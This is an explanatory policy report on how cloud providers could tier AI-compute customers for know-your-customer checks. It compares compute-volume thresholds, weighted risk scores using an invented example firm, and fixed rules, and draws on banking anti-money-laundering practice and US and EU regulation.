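# Scoring cloud customers by compute volume, jurisdiction, ownership and workload

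## What a customer risk tier decides, and what it is meant to find

Companies that train or run large AI models need specialized chips, and many rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. A customer risk tier is the level of scrutiny that a provider applies to a customer. The provider checks little beyond the account name and means of payment in a low tier, but in a high tier its staff ask who owns the customer and what the chips are for, and they may turn the customer away. It is an open question which facts about a customer should decide the tier.

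### Renting chips

The industry calls this arrangement infrastructure as a service. The customer controls servers remotely and runs its own software on them, so it can train a new model and decide what that model will and won't do, whereas a chatbot's users are bound by the choices of the company behind it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. It counts a firm as a compute provider if the firm offers hardware flexible enough for customers to define the use, and it excludes services that only offer pre-configured models.

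Developers rent AI chips because a data center with tens of thousands of them costs a great deal up front. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can cut off a renter at any moment, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip or control its use.

The provider has only a partial view of its customer, though. It bills by the chip-hour, so it knows which chips the customer has, how many, for how long, and how the network connects them. It does not normally see the customer's code or data, and some providers sell "confidential computing" services that make this technically impossible. Heim and colleagues think that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to distinguish training a large model from running one, and to estimate how much computation each job used. Finding out what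 data went into the training would require direct access to the customer's files. Resellers buy capacity in bulk and rent it out, so a provider can know its reseller well but still know very little about the people using the chips.

### Standard checks and enhanced due diligence

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. US law requires banks to identify their customers and the people who own them, assess the risk they pose, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. Banks must also look more closely at customers they judge to be higher-risk, which is called enhanced due diligence. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, even though only a minority of customers get this closer examination.

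Cloud providers have usually checked their customers less thoroughly by comparison. They collect names, addresses and other basic account details, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). When Egan and Heim wrote, US providers were not required to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips.

As an example of this closer examination, Egan and Heim propose that a customer above a set level of compute provide proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. The customer would also name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it, and give their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses. It would outline what it wanted the compute for. The provider would check the answers against government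 registries and, where relevant, look into anyone subletting the chips.

After the rental begins, the provider keeps watching for a project that outgrows its stated scope, or for usage that looks like training when the customer said it would only run a finished model. The provider reports any customer that matches a high-risk profile the government has defined. It can also refuse to rent, or stop renting. In the version BlueDot Impact describes, the government could have a developer's compute cut off for violating the scheme. A 2024 US proposal on cloud customer identification contained a similar power over foreign accounts.

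A customer can reach a high tier without doing anything suspicious. Egan and Heim want providers to track cumulative use and start the closer check as a customer approaches the threshold. A start-up whose contract keeps growing could have to answer questions about its shareholders in the middle of a project.

The tier also does not establish that anyone has broken a rule. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treat such checks as a way to detect violations, followed by an investigation if there is reason for suspicion, and only then by enforcement. A refusal also binds only the provider that makes it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of customer checks that a company turned away by one provider can spread its work over several others or move it to another jurisdiction.

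### Three kinds of target

This effort is useful only if it is directed at the right customers, and which customers those are depends on what the check is for. Allison and Triolo saw the 2024 proposal as an attempt to solve three problems: hackers working from rented servers, Chinese companies getting around chip controls, and the dangers of very advanced models. Each problem has its own target customer, the kind the check is meant to find.

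US export rules require a license before the most advanced chips can go to a company if it or its ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These companies are the barred buyers. For some years they appeared to be free to rent the chips they could not buy, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links that gap to the surge of advanced chips into Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbors. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, now restricts large rentals of this kind through its remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. A search for barred buyers depends mostly on the customer's identity.

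An undisclosed developer is a different sort of target. It is anyone building a very capable model without telling the authorities, and it might be a well-known company in the country that wrote the rule. Heim and colleagues therefore want record keeping to cover domestic customers as well as foreign ones. The size of the computing job distinguishes this target. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define large-scale AI development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and warn that their methods may not work for anything small.

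Other customers are attackers, who rent servers to break into other people's networks. Official interest in cloud customers began with them. A US executive order of January 2021 on verifying foreign account holders followed the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia got into government networks partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services. Attackers may need very little compute. Egan and Heim concede that less advanced models can already help with targeted cyberattacks, and that a scheme with a high compute threshold would miss them.

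If a provider learns that a customer's ultimate parent is in Shanghai, that comes close to settling whether the customer is a barred buyer. It helps very little in finding undisclosed developers, because a California laboratory with American shareholders can conceal a training run just as well, and a test based on foreign ownership would miss it. It is also a poor guide to attackers, because when someone hijacks a respectable firm's account, the provider still sees that firm's ownership.

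Compute volume helps identify undisclosed developers, since renting thousands of chips for several months is close to the definition of one. It doesn't help identify an attacker who uses only a handful of servers. For barred buyers, volume indicates how much is at stake if the customer is one, but not whether it is.

Avellar and Grunewald's terms for chip exports are useful here. End-user verification checks whether the entity getting the compute is legitimate, and end-use verification checks whether the compute is going to a prohibited purpose. Barred buyers are mostly an end-user problem. Undisclosed developers and attackers are mostly end-use problems, which look harder. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of enhanced KYC checks as medium, but that of comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business as low. A claim that a signal "works" is therefore meaningful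 only if it names the target.

### Measuring compute: FLOP and TPP

Compute thresholds use two units, FLOP and total processing performance (TPP). A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one multiplication. A count of FLOP measures the total work in a job, however long it takes, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. TPP is the US export-control measure of how powerful a chip is. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips.

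Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

and a group of 758 of them has an aggregate TPP of

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

or about 12 million, the level at which the remote access rule starts to apply. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a rounder figure from TechCrunch, about 750 chips.

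To find out how much work those chips can do, multiply the number of chips by the peak speed, the running time in seconds and the utilization. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Assume 40% utilization and a rental of 90 days, which is 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds. Then

758 × (989.5 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

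or roughly 2e24 in the notation that most policy papers use, a 2 followed by 24 zeros.

The two units can rank the same customers differently, because a limit in TPP caps the computing power a customer has at any one time, while a limit in FLOP caps the total computation it accumulates. A customer that rents the 758 chips for one day instead of 90 has the same aggregate TPP but performs only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, a ninetieth of the original total. Another customer could rent 7,580 chips for nine days and match the original total exactly, with ten times the aggregate TPP.

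The two measures also differ in when the provider can know them. The provider can calculate aggregate TPP from the order form, but the FLOP count builds up over the life of the rental. Egan and Heim call the FLOP count easily identifiable from billing records, but that is only really true of the chip-hours. The count also depends on utilization, which the provider has to estimate if it doesn't measure it. The 90-day rental comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% utilization and three times that at 60%.

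### Base rate, precision and recall

Whatever the unit, a threshold separates the customers the provider flags for enhanced due diligence from the rest. Three quantities describe how well it separates them.

Suppose a provider has ten customers, two of which are barred buyers. The base rate is the share of target customers among all customers before the provider considers any signal, which here is 20%. The provider then flags every customer renting more than 500 chips. This flags four customers, one of which is a barred buyer.

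Precision is the share of flagged customers who are target customers, here 25%. Recall is the share of target customers who are flagged, here 50%.

Picking four customers at random would give an expected precision of 20%, so the chip count barely improves on chance. Three harmless customers have to produce their shareholder records, while the second barred buyer keeps renting. Flagging all ten customers would catch both barred buyers and raise recall to 100%, but precision would fall to the 20% base rate and the tier would no longer distinguish between customers.

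Suppose the same ten customers include one undisclosed developer, which is among the four already flagged. For finding undisclosed developers, the base rate is 10%, precision is 25% and recall is 100%, so the same flag now does two and a half times as well as picking customers at random.

Two barred buyers among ten customers is a generous assumption. If the provider has 1,000 customers, still with only two barred buyers, and the flag still catches half of the barred buyers and three-eighths of everyone else, it flags one barred buyer and about 374 other companies. Recall is still 50%, but precision falls below 0.3%, although the test itself is no worse. When targets are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct hits.

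### Three designs

There are three competing designs for setting the tier. Compute-only tiers depend only on how much compute a customer rents. A weighted score gives points or statistical weights to several signals, such as location, ownership and workload, and the total determines the customer's risk band. A fixed multi-factor rule is a published test that applies only when a customer meets all of its conditions.

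## The case for tiers set by compute volume alone

Volume tiers are the simplest of the three designs. The regulator publishes a compute threshold, and every customer that rents more than that gets enhanced due diligence, whoever it is and whatever it wants the chips for.

### The advantages of a single number

Providers already have data on compute volume in their billing records, so they don't have to ask the customer anything. They also tend to hear about the largest rentals in advance. Egan and Heim point out that orders on this scale cost tens of millions of dollars, usually go through a sales team, and require customers to reserve thousands of scarce chips ahead of time.

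Compute volume is hard to fake. A customer can hide its owner behind a shell company with some paperwork, but to look small it has to compute less or split up the work. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods ends up with a weaker model. Splitting a training run is also hard, because the chips need fast connections to each other. Splitting the work is easier for a customer that only runs a finished model, since separate machines can answer separate users.

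A published compute threshold applies equally to customers of every nationality. The provider doesn't have to decide which countries are suspicious, and domestic companies get no exemption. Customers can also predict their tier. Heim and Koessler note that developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute before they start, and that easily measured quantities make it clear whom a rule covers. A start-up that knows the threshold can prepare its shareholder records before its contract exceeds it.

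Two providers that receive the same order should put the customer in the same tier, and this is harder to guarantee when staff have to judge how risky a customer seems. If the threshold is in FLOP, though, the regulator has to set one utilization figure for all providers, or their totals for identical rentals will differ.

Finally, the checks fall on customers that can afford them. Heim and Koessler estimate that training with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and with 10²⁶ about $70 million, on the optimistic assumption that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar case for regulating developers by compute, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year.

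### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023) apply this reasoning to cloud customers, although their proposal doesn't rely on volume alone. They suggest an initial threshold at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and say that only a handful of models would have reached that threshold.

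The provider would get a warning when a customer's running total of compute reaches levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer hasn't completed the closer check by the time it reaches the threshold, the provider would cut off its access.

Egan and Heim want the government to be responsible for the threshold, with a new unit in the US Department of Commerce running the scheme and regular reviews of the threshold in consultation with industry. Better training methods would be a reason to lower it, because developers could then build the same model with less compute. If society got better at coping with powerful models, that would be a reason to raise it.

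Egan and Heim predict that most customers will fall far below the threshold and a few well above it, because AI projects differ in scale by orders of magnitude. If they are right, a factor-of-two error in the FLOP estimate would change very few customers' tiers.

Other signals come in once a customer is over the threshold, when the provider compares it with the government's high-risk profile. Egan and Heim list what that profile might include:

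- the customer is on a US sanctions list, or on the Entity List of foreign organizations under special export restrictions
- its owners, directors or board members have strong ties to a country of concern
- its internet addresses are in such a country, or large amounts of data flow to or from one
- the source of its money is unclear
- it wants far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models

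They would also stop providers from renting above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List without a license. Providers would therefore treat nationalities equally only when deciding whom to examine, which depends on volume alone. Ownership, location and funding would strongly influence whom they report.

Egan and Heim suggest combining their scheme with the identity checks in the January 2021 executive order, so that all customers get a light check and only those above the threshold get the full one.

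### Compute as a proxy for risk

All this assumes that the customers using the most compute are the ones most worth examining. The research on that assumption is mostly about models and their training compute, the total number of operations used to train each one.

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through three correlations. More training compute goes with lower loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and more capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or if they malfunction. Because none of these correlations is perfect, Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

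Proponents still prefer compute volume as a starting point because the alternatives are hard to use. Capability tests are a better guide to a model's risks, but nobody can run them before the model exists. A developer can also choose favorable tests or train the model to do badly on them. Compute can be estimated before training begins, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model.

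Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to serve only as an "initial filter". The threshold determines which models get a closer look, and evaluations and risk assessments then determine which safety measures are necessary. EU law already does something similar with online platforms, which must assess systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler are more willing to attach firm duties to compute when the threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. They give the example of using a threshold to choose which large cloud providers must run KYC checks.

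Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that compute and risk are only loosely related and that the relationship is changing quickly. According to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer on her essay, she then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a language model developer.

Hooker's main evidence is the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker attributes much of the progress to better data and techniques that add little or no training compute.

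She also looks at the one threshold that regulators had set for a specific field. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations. One model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded that threshold by a factor of six but did not appear to be much more dangerous than earlier models. She adds that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ for general models.

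The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. A small model can take a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. Hooker's point about the missing justification is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler acknowledge high uncertainty about how much risk goes with a given amount of compute.

They reply mainly that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. Neither side wants compute to determine which safety measures a developer must take, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to decide who gets examined first. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with an index of several measures and examine roughly the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year. Using a percentile for cloud customers would lose much of the predictability that makes volume attractive, because a company's tier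 would depend on how much everyone else rented.

Researchers still disagreed about compute thresholds a year later. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three camps: some support well-designed thresholds, some want to avoid them, and others accept them only when combined with measures closer to the actual risk.

### Efficiency and inference since 2024

The link between compute and capability has become less stable since that exchange. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the low end, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. At the high end, it would need 2.8 × 10²¹, which 758 H100s at 40% utilization could finish in under three hours. To keep the threshold tied to a fixed level of capability, a regulator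 has to lower it over time, but estimates this far apart make it very hard to say how fast.

Lowering the threshold brings in more companies, and the number above a fixed threshold is already growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The argument that thresholds affect only a handful of developers was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker each year unless regulators raise the threshold, which would make them miss efficient models.

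The other change is heavier use of inference, or running a finished model. A model can produce better answers by reasoning at length, or by generating many answers from which a program picks the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference compute, which is expected to shift further towards inference. It suggests estimating capability from a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that they all depend on training compute and attach no obligations to inference.

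Chip-hours include both training and inference, so a cloud customer can't get under a volume tier by moving work from one to the other. But this makes the total harder to interpret, because 10²⁵ FLOP might come from training a new model or from a year of answering customer service questions. Egan and Heim left large-scale inference outside the scope of their proposal. They also warn that repeated experiments can push a developer's total usage to two to four times the compute of the training run, so total usage can overstate the size of a customer's model even if the customer only does training.

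### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with other criteria. It is only a partial comparison because the Act classifies models, not customers, and puts the duties on their developers. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

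The presumption is rebuttable. As Heim and Koessler explain, a developer can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite being over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below it if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. For that decision it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include:

- the number of parameters, and the quality and size of the training data
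- the amount of training compute
- the types of input and output
- the model's capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of such criteria, and the Annex does not combine them into a score. Exceeding the compute threshold is therefore enough to include a model provisionally, but a model below it may still be included.

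A cloud scheme could copy this. A large customer would get enhanced due diligence unless it showed that it was, say, a weather service, and a regulator could designate a small customer that looked dangerous. Someone would still have to judge the exceptions. In the EU one central authority does this, while a cloud scheme could leave it to each provider.

The EU has also had trouble keeping its compute threshold current. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when technology makes this necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission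 had not committed to one, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

### Small dangerous users and large harmless ones

The most obvious gap in a volume tier is the customer that starts from somebody else's model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% is 10²³. A customer with 64 H100s at 40% utilization could use that much compute in about 46 days and stay far below a threshold of 10²⁵.

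Some other dangerous work, like hacking, needs little compute to begin with. Heim and Koessler say that specialized biological models generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones.

A large user can also try to look like several small ones. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers started splitting their money across accounts and days, which is now a crime in the US. Egan and Heim expect cloud customers to try the same. They want providers to share information about customers, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. One technical option is private set intersection, which would let two providers find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

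A volume tier also brings in large ordinary businesses. Suppose a retailer keeps 1,000 H100s busy all year running a shopping assistant. At 40% utilization, it uses about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it has to disclose its directors' home addresses although it has never trained a model. If the running total never resets, any steady customer will eventually cross the threshold. Customers like this retailer may also fill the gap that Egan and Heim expected between small users and frontier developers, which would create many more borderline cases.

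Defenders of volume-based tiers reply that a first filter only has to be easy to apply and hard to evade. It doesn't have to be right about every customer, because the next step is a check, not a penalty. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls thresholds imperfect but one of the best options for triggering further scrutiny. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise defends compute as a pragmatic, indirect proxy, though it also suggests considering how fast the chips can exchange data.

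This answers the retailer's complaint well, provided the check is quick. Egan and Heim think it would be, since companies already keep ownership records for their banks. It deals much less well with the fine-tuning customer, who never reaches the second step. Egan and Heim would leave such cases to other safeguards, such as intelligence monitoring. With their light check on everyone else, a provider would know the names of its small customers but have little idea which of them to worry about.

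## The case for a weighted score

A weighted score lets the provider rank all its customers, including the small ones that a volume tier leaves out. The customers with the highest scores get enhanced due diligence.

### Several moderate signals against one strong one

A Chinese shareholder, an office in a country that chip smugglers use, and a workload that doesn't match the contract can each have an innocent explanation. A customer with all three is more suspicious than a customer with one, but a provider that checks only one of these facts won't notice the combination.

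At the provider with 1,000 customers, two of them barred buyers, the odds that a randomly chosen customer is a barred buyer are 2 to 998, or about 0.002. If a signal is three times as common among barred buyers as among other customers, a customer that shows it has triple the odds. A customer that shows three such signals has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the original odds, or about a 5.1% probability of being a barred buyer. A customer that shows only one signal, but one that is ten times as common among barred buyers, has a probability of about 2%.

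So three moderate signals can matter more than one strong signal, but only if they are independent. Companies with an office in Singapore may also be more likely to have Chinese investors, in which case counting both facts partly double-counts the same evidence. In the extreme case, all three signals reflect a single fact, and the probability is only about 0.6%.

A weighted score also helps a provider use limited staff time. If staff can do 20 full checks a month, they can check the 20 highest-ranked customers. Twenty checks on customers who each have a 5.1% probability of being a barred buyer would find about one on average, while twenty checks at 2% would find 0.4. A fixed threshold isn't tied to the number of checks staff can do, so five customers might exceed it, or two hundred.

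Financial regulators make a similar argument. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has proposed a common method for rating law firms, estate agents, football clubs and other non-financial businesses. According to Cyprus Mail's *CySEC urges Cyprus firms to join AMLA anti-money laundering consultations* (2026), AMLA says this would help supervisors focus their resources on higher-risk businesses and would reduce how much small businesses have to report.

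A score also allows for responses between nothing and a full investigation. A provider could ask a medium-risk customer two questions about its owners, and ask only high-risk customers for their board members' home addresses. And a score is harder to evade than a single threshold. A customer can get under a limit of 758 chips by renting 750, but this barely changes a score that also depends on its shareholders, its location and what it does with the chips.

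### Building a score

The provider first chooses the factors. Each should have some connection to the target customer, and the provider has to be able to observe it. A factor that nobody can check, such as the customer's own description of its plans, mostly helps customers who lie well.

Each factor then needs a scale. Compute suits a scale in powers of ten: 0 for fewer than 10 chips, 1 for 10 to 99, 2 for 100 to 999, 3 for 1,000 to 9,999, and 4 for 10,000 or more. For ownership, a customer could get a 0 if the provider has identified all its owners and none is in a Country Group D:5 country. It could get a 3 if owners in such a country hold 25 to 50 percent, and a 4 if they hold a majority or the customer refuses to answer.

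The next step is to decide how much each factor counts. In an expert-set score, people who know the field simply choose the weights, and the total is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the customer's reading on one factor and each w is that factor's weight.

The alternative is to let past cases determine the weights, usually with a logistic model:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

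Here p is the estimated probability that the customer is a target, b₀ reflects the base rate, and the other b's are the weights. A statistician feeds in a set of customers whose true status is known, and the software finds the weights that fit them best. A weight of 1.1 means that each extra point on that factor multiplies the odds by e^1.1, or about 3. Three such factors add up to 3.3, and e^3.3 is about 27, as in the example above. Adding up points makes sense because adding weights in the model multiplies the odds.

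Next, the provider divides the scores into bands. The cutoffs depend partly on risk and partly on budget, since a lower cutoff for the high band means more checks.

Most scores also need overrides, which force a high rating whatever the total. A customer whose ultimate parent is in China should not be rated medium just because it rents few chips and pays on time. Overrides are useful for facts that justify a high rating on their own, but too many of them would leave the weights with little effect on the ratings.

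Finally, the provider must keep the score up to date. AMLA published guidelines on this for banks and other covered businesses on 2 December 2026. Abbott Pugh (2026), who runs a tool for ownership data, quotes the main passages in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*. A change in legal form, in ownership or in who may act for the customer can trigger a review, and AMLA wants firms to look for such changes in company registers. A new shareholder means an immediate review. Inactive low-risk customers can have a lighter review, though it may still include checking the registers. When a firm has to verify something, it cannot rely on the customer's word alone.

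Under the June draft of the same guidelines, a firm that can't get updated information from an uncooperative customer may temporarily suspend or restrict the customer's transactions before ending the relationship, according to Mondaq's *AMLA Publishes Draft Guidelines On Ongoing Monitoring Under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026). A cloud provider could similarly refuse to add chips to a contract until the customer answers.

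### One customer under different weights

Kestrel Imaging is an invented company with an office in Singapore. It rents 400 H100s in a Malaysian data center and says it uses them to run a finished model that reads medical scans. A fund in Shenzhen owns 30% of the company and the founders own the rest. At 40% utilization, Kestrel would use about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is half of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so a volume tier at that level would not cover the company.

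Suppose the provider rates five factors from 0 to 4 and multiplies each rating by a weight. The weights add up to 25, so the highest possible score is 100. A score below 35 is low risk, 35 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high. The table shows two scores for Kestrel, one with equal weights and one with weights that emphasize ownership and location.

| Factor | Reading | Equal weight | Points | Ownership-heavy weight | Points |
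|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute volume (400 chips) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Location (Singapore office, chips in Malaysia) | 3 | 5 | 15 | 6 | 18 |
| Ownership (30% held from Shenzhen) | 3 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 27 |
| Chip type (H100) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Workload (mostly inference, a few long runs at full load) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 25 | 55 | 25 | 61 |

Kestrel is a medium risk with equal weights and a high risk with ownership-heavy weights, although Kestrel itself has not changed. If the provider then moves just one unit of weight from ownership to workload, the total drops to 59 and Kestrel returns to the medium band.

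New information can have the same effect as new weights. If the Shenzhen fund raises its stake to 51%, Kestrel's ownership reading goes from 3 to 4, and its total score is 60 points even with equal weights. An override for parents in Country Group D:5 would put Kestrel in the high band without the need to calculate a score.

The right weights depend on the target. Ownership-heavy weights make sense in a search for barred buyers. In a search for undisclosed developers, the provider might instead give compute a weight of 10, workload 8, chip type 5, and location and ownership 1 each. Two other customers help show the difference: the retailer with 1,000 H100s and a shopping assistant, and an entirely American-owned California laboratory that is secretly training a large model on 10,000 H100s. Both get 0 for location and ownership and 2 for chip type. The retailer gets 3 for compute and 0 for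 workload, and the laboratory gets 4 for both.

| Customer | Equal weights | Weights for barred buyers | Weights for undisclosed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel Imaging | 55 (medium) | 61 (high) | 44 (medium) |
| Retailer | 25 (low) | 15 (low) | 40 (medium) |
| California laboratory | 50 (medium) | 34 (low) | 82 (high) |

A provider would flag Kestrel for enhanced due diligence if it used the weights for barred buyers, the laboratory if it used the weights for undisclosed developers, and no customer if it used equal weights. A provider that wants to find more than one kind of target should therefore calculate a separate score for each kind and act on the highest, instead of combining them into one.

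The laboratory's score of 34 also shows that whenever points are added up, good readings on some factors can cancel out an alarming reading on another. The provider could fix this by adding an override for any customer above 10²⁵ FLOP, which the laboratory would reach in about 29 days at 40% utilization. But the retailer would reach it too, so the override would bring back the false alarm that the score avoided.

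### How banks rate their customers

Banks have worked this way for years. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, tells countries and financial firms to take a risk-based approach. They should identify their risks and take stronger measures where the risk is higher, and they may take simpler ones where it is lower. FATF's examples of risk factors concern the customer, the countries involved, the product or service, and how the bank delivers it. FATF does not give banks a formula for combining these factors.

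In the EU, EBA's *Guidelines on ML/TF risk factors* are more specific. EBA is the European Banking Authority, and ML/TF stands for money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks may give some factors more weight than others, and they may choose different weights for different products or kinds of customer. But EBA attaches conditions to this freedom:

- no single factor should have an undue influence on the rating
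- economic or profit considerations must not affect it
- the weights must not make it impossible for any customer to come out as high-risk
- the weights cannot cancel a high rating that the law itself requires
- staff must be able to override an automatic score, and they should record why they did so

The condition about profit would matter a great deal for cloud companies. A sales team doesn't want to annoy a customer that rents thousands of chips, and it may also know the most about that customer. If sales staff can adjust the readings, a large contract could lower a customer's risk rating when it should raise it.

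The condition about single factors is harder to apply. Ownership supplies 27 of Kestrel's 61 points under the ownership-heavy weights, or 44%. That might well be too much for a bank, but it could be too little for a cloud provider looking for barred buyers, because US export law depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. No equivalent fact nearly settles whether a bank customer is laundering money, so a cloud regulator shouldn't copy this condition without considering what its score is meant to detect.

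Staff can override a rating in either direction. A compliance officer who knows that Kestrel's Shenzhen investor is a well-known medical fund could lower Kestrel's rating, and one who has seen the same director behind three closed accounts could raise it. The written reason matters because a supervisor can read it later, and because many overrides in the same direction suggest that one of the weights is wrong.

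AMLA has not yet changed much about weighting. It finished taking over EBA's anti-money-laundering functions on 1 January 2026, but EBA's guidelines stay in force until AMLA replaces them (AMLA, 2026), and AMLA still lists them among its current instruments. AMLA's own guidelines on customer risk factors were due by 10 July 2026, according to the law firm Arendt's *Regulation on prevention of use of financial system for ML/TF purposes (AMLR)*, but they look late. FIAU's *Annex XI Planning on RTS/ITS/GL* (2026), a timetable from Malta's financial intelligence unit, put the consultation in the third quarter of 2026 and the final draft in the fourth.

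The changes so far concern the work around the score. Firms must assess the risks of their whole business as well as those of each customer, and one of the two sets of guidelines from December 2026 creates a common method for this. Paperjam's *Risque anti-blanchiment*, a report from Luxembourg, notes that assessing these risks was already compulsory there. The new requirement is that firms show how their controls reduce the risk in practice.

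AMLA has also finished its rules on what a firm must collect once it has chosen a level of scrutiny. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) cover simplified, standard and enhanced due diligence. Mondaq's *AMLA Finalises Three Sets Of Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026) reports that the standards are now with the European Commission and will apply six months after they enter into force. The EU has therefore done more to standardize what each level of scrutiny involves than how a bank chooses the level.

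The EU has been moving towards central control of the ratings that supervisors give to the firms they oversee. The law firm Harneys explains that, under proposals drawn up by EBA, AMLA would set the scoring thresholds and weights for each review cycle and monitor how national supervisors apply them. But Abbott Pugh notes that, in the December guidelines on monitoring customers, AMLA considered telling firms which registers to consult and chose general principles instead.

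A cloud regulator would have the same choice between publishing one set of weights for all providers and publishing EBA-style conditions under which each provider sets its own. If providers set their own weights, the same customer may get different ratings from different providers.

### How far US cloud policy has gone

US policy has borrowed risk terms from banking, but it has not adopted scores. The closest it has come is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule the US Department of Commerce proposed on 29 January 2024. It would have required every US provider of rented computing to run a customer identification program and to require the same of its foreign resellers.

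Under the program's fixed minimum, providers would collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it uses to access the account. They would collect the same information about the customer's beneficial owners. The Department left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

Providers would have to collect this information from everyone but verify it only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. Above the minimum, they could design their own "risk-based" procedures, as long as these gave them a reasonable belief about the customer's true identity. The Department defined "risk-based" by the services a provider sells, how customers open accounts, what identifying information is available and the provider's customer base.

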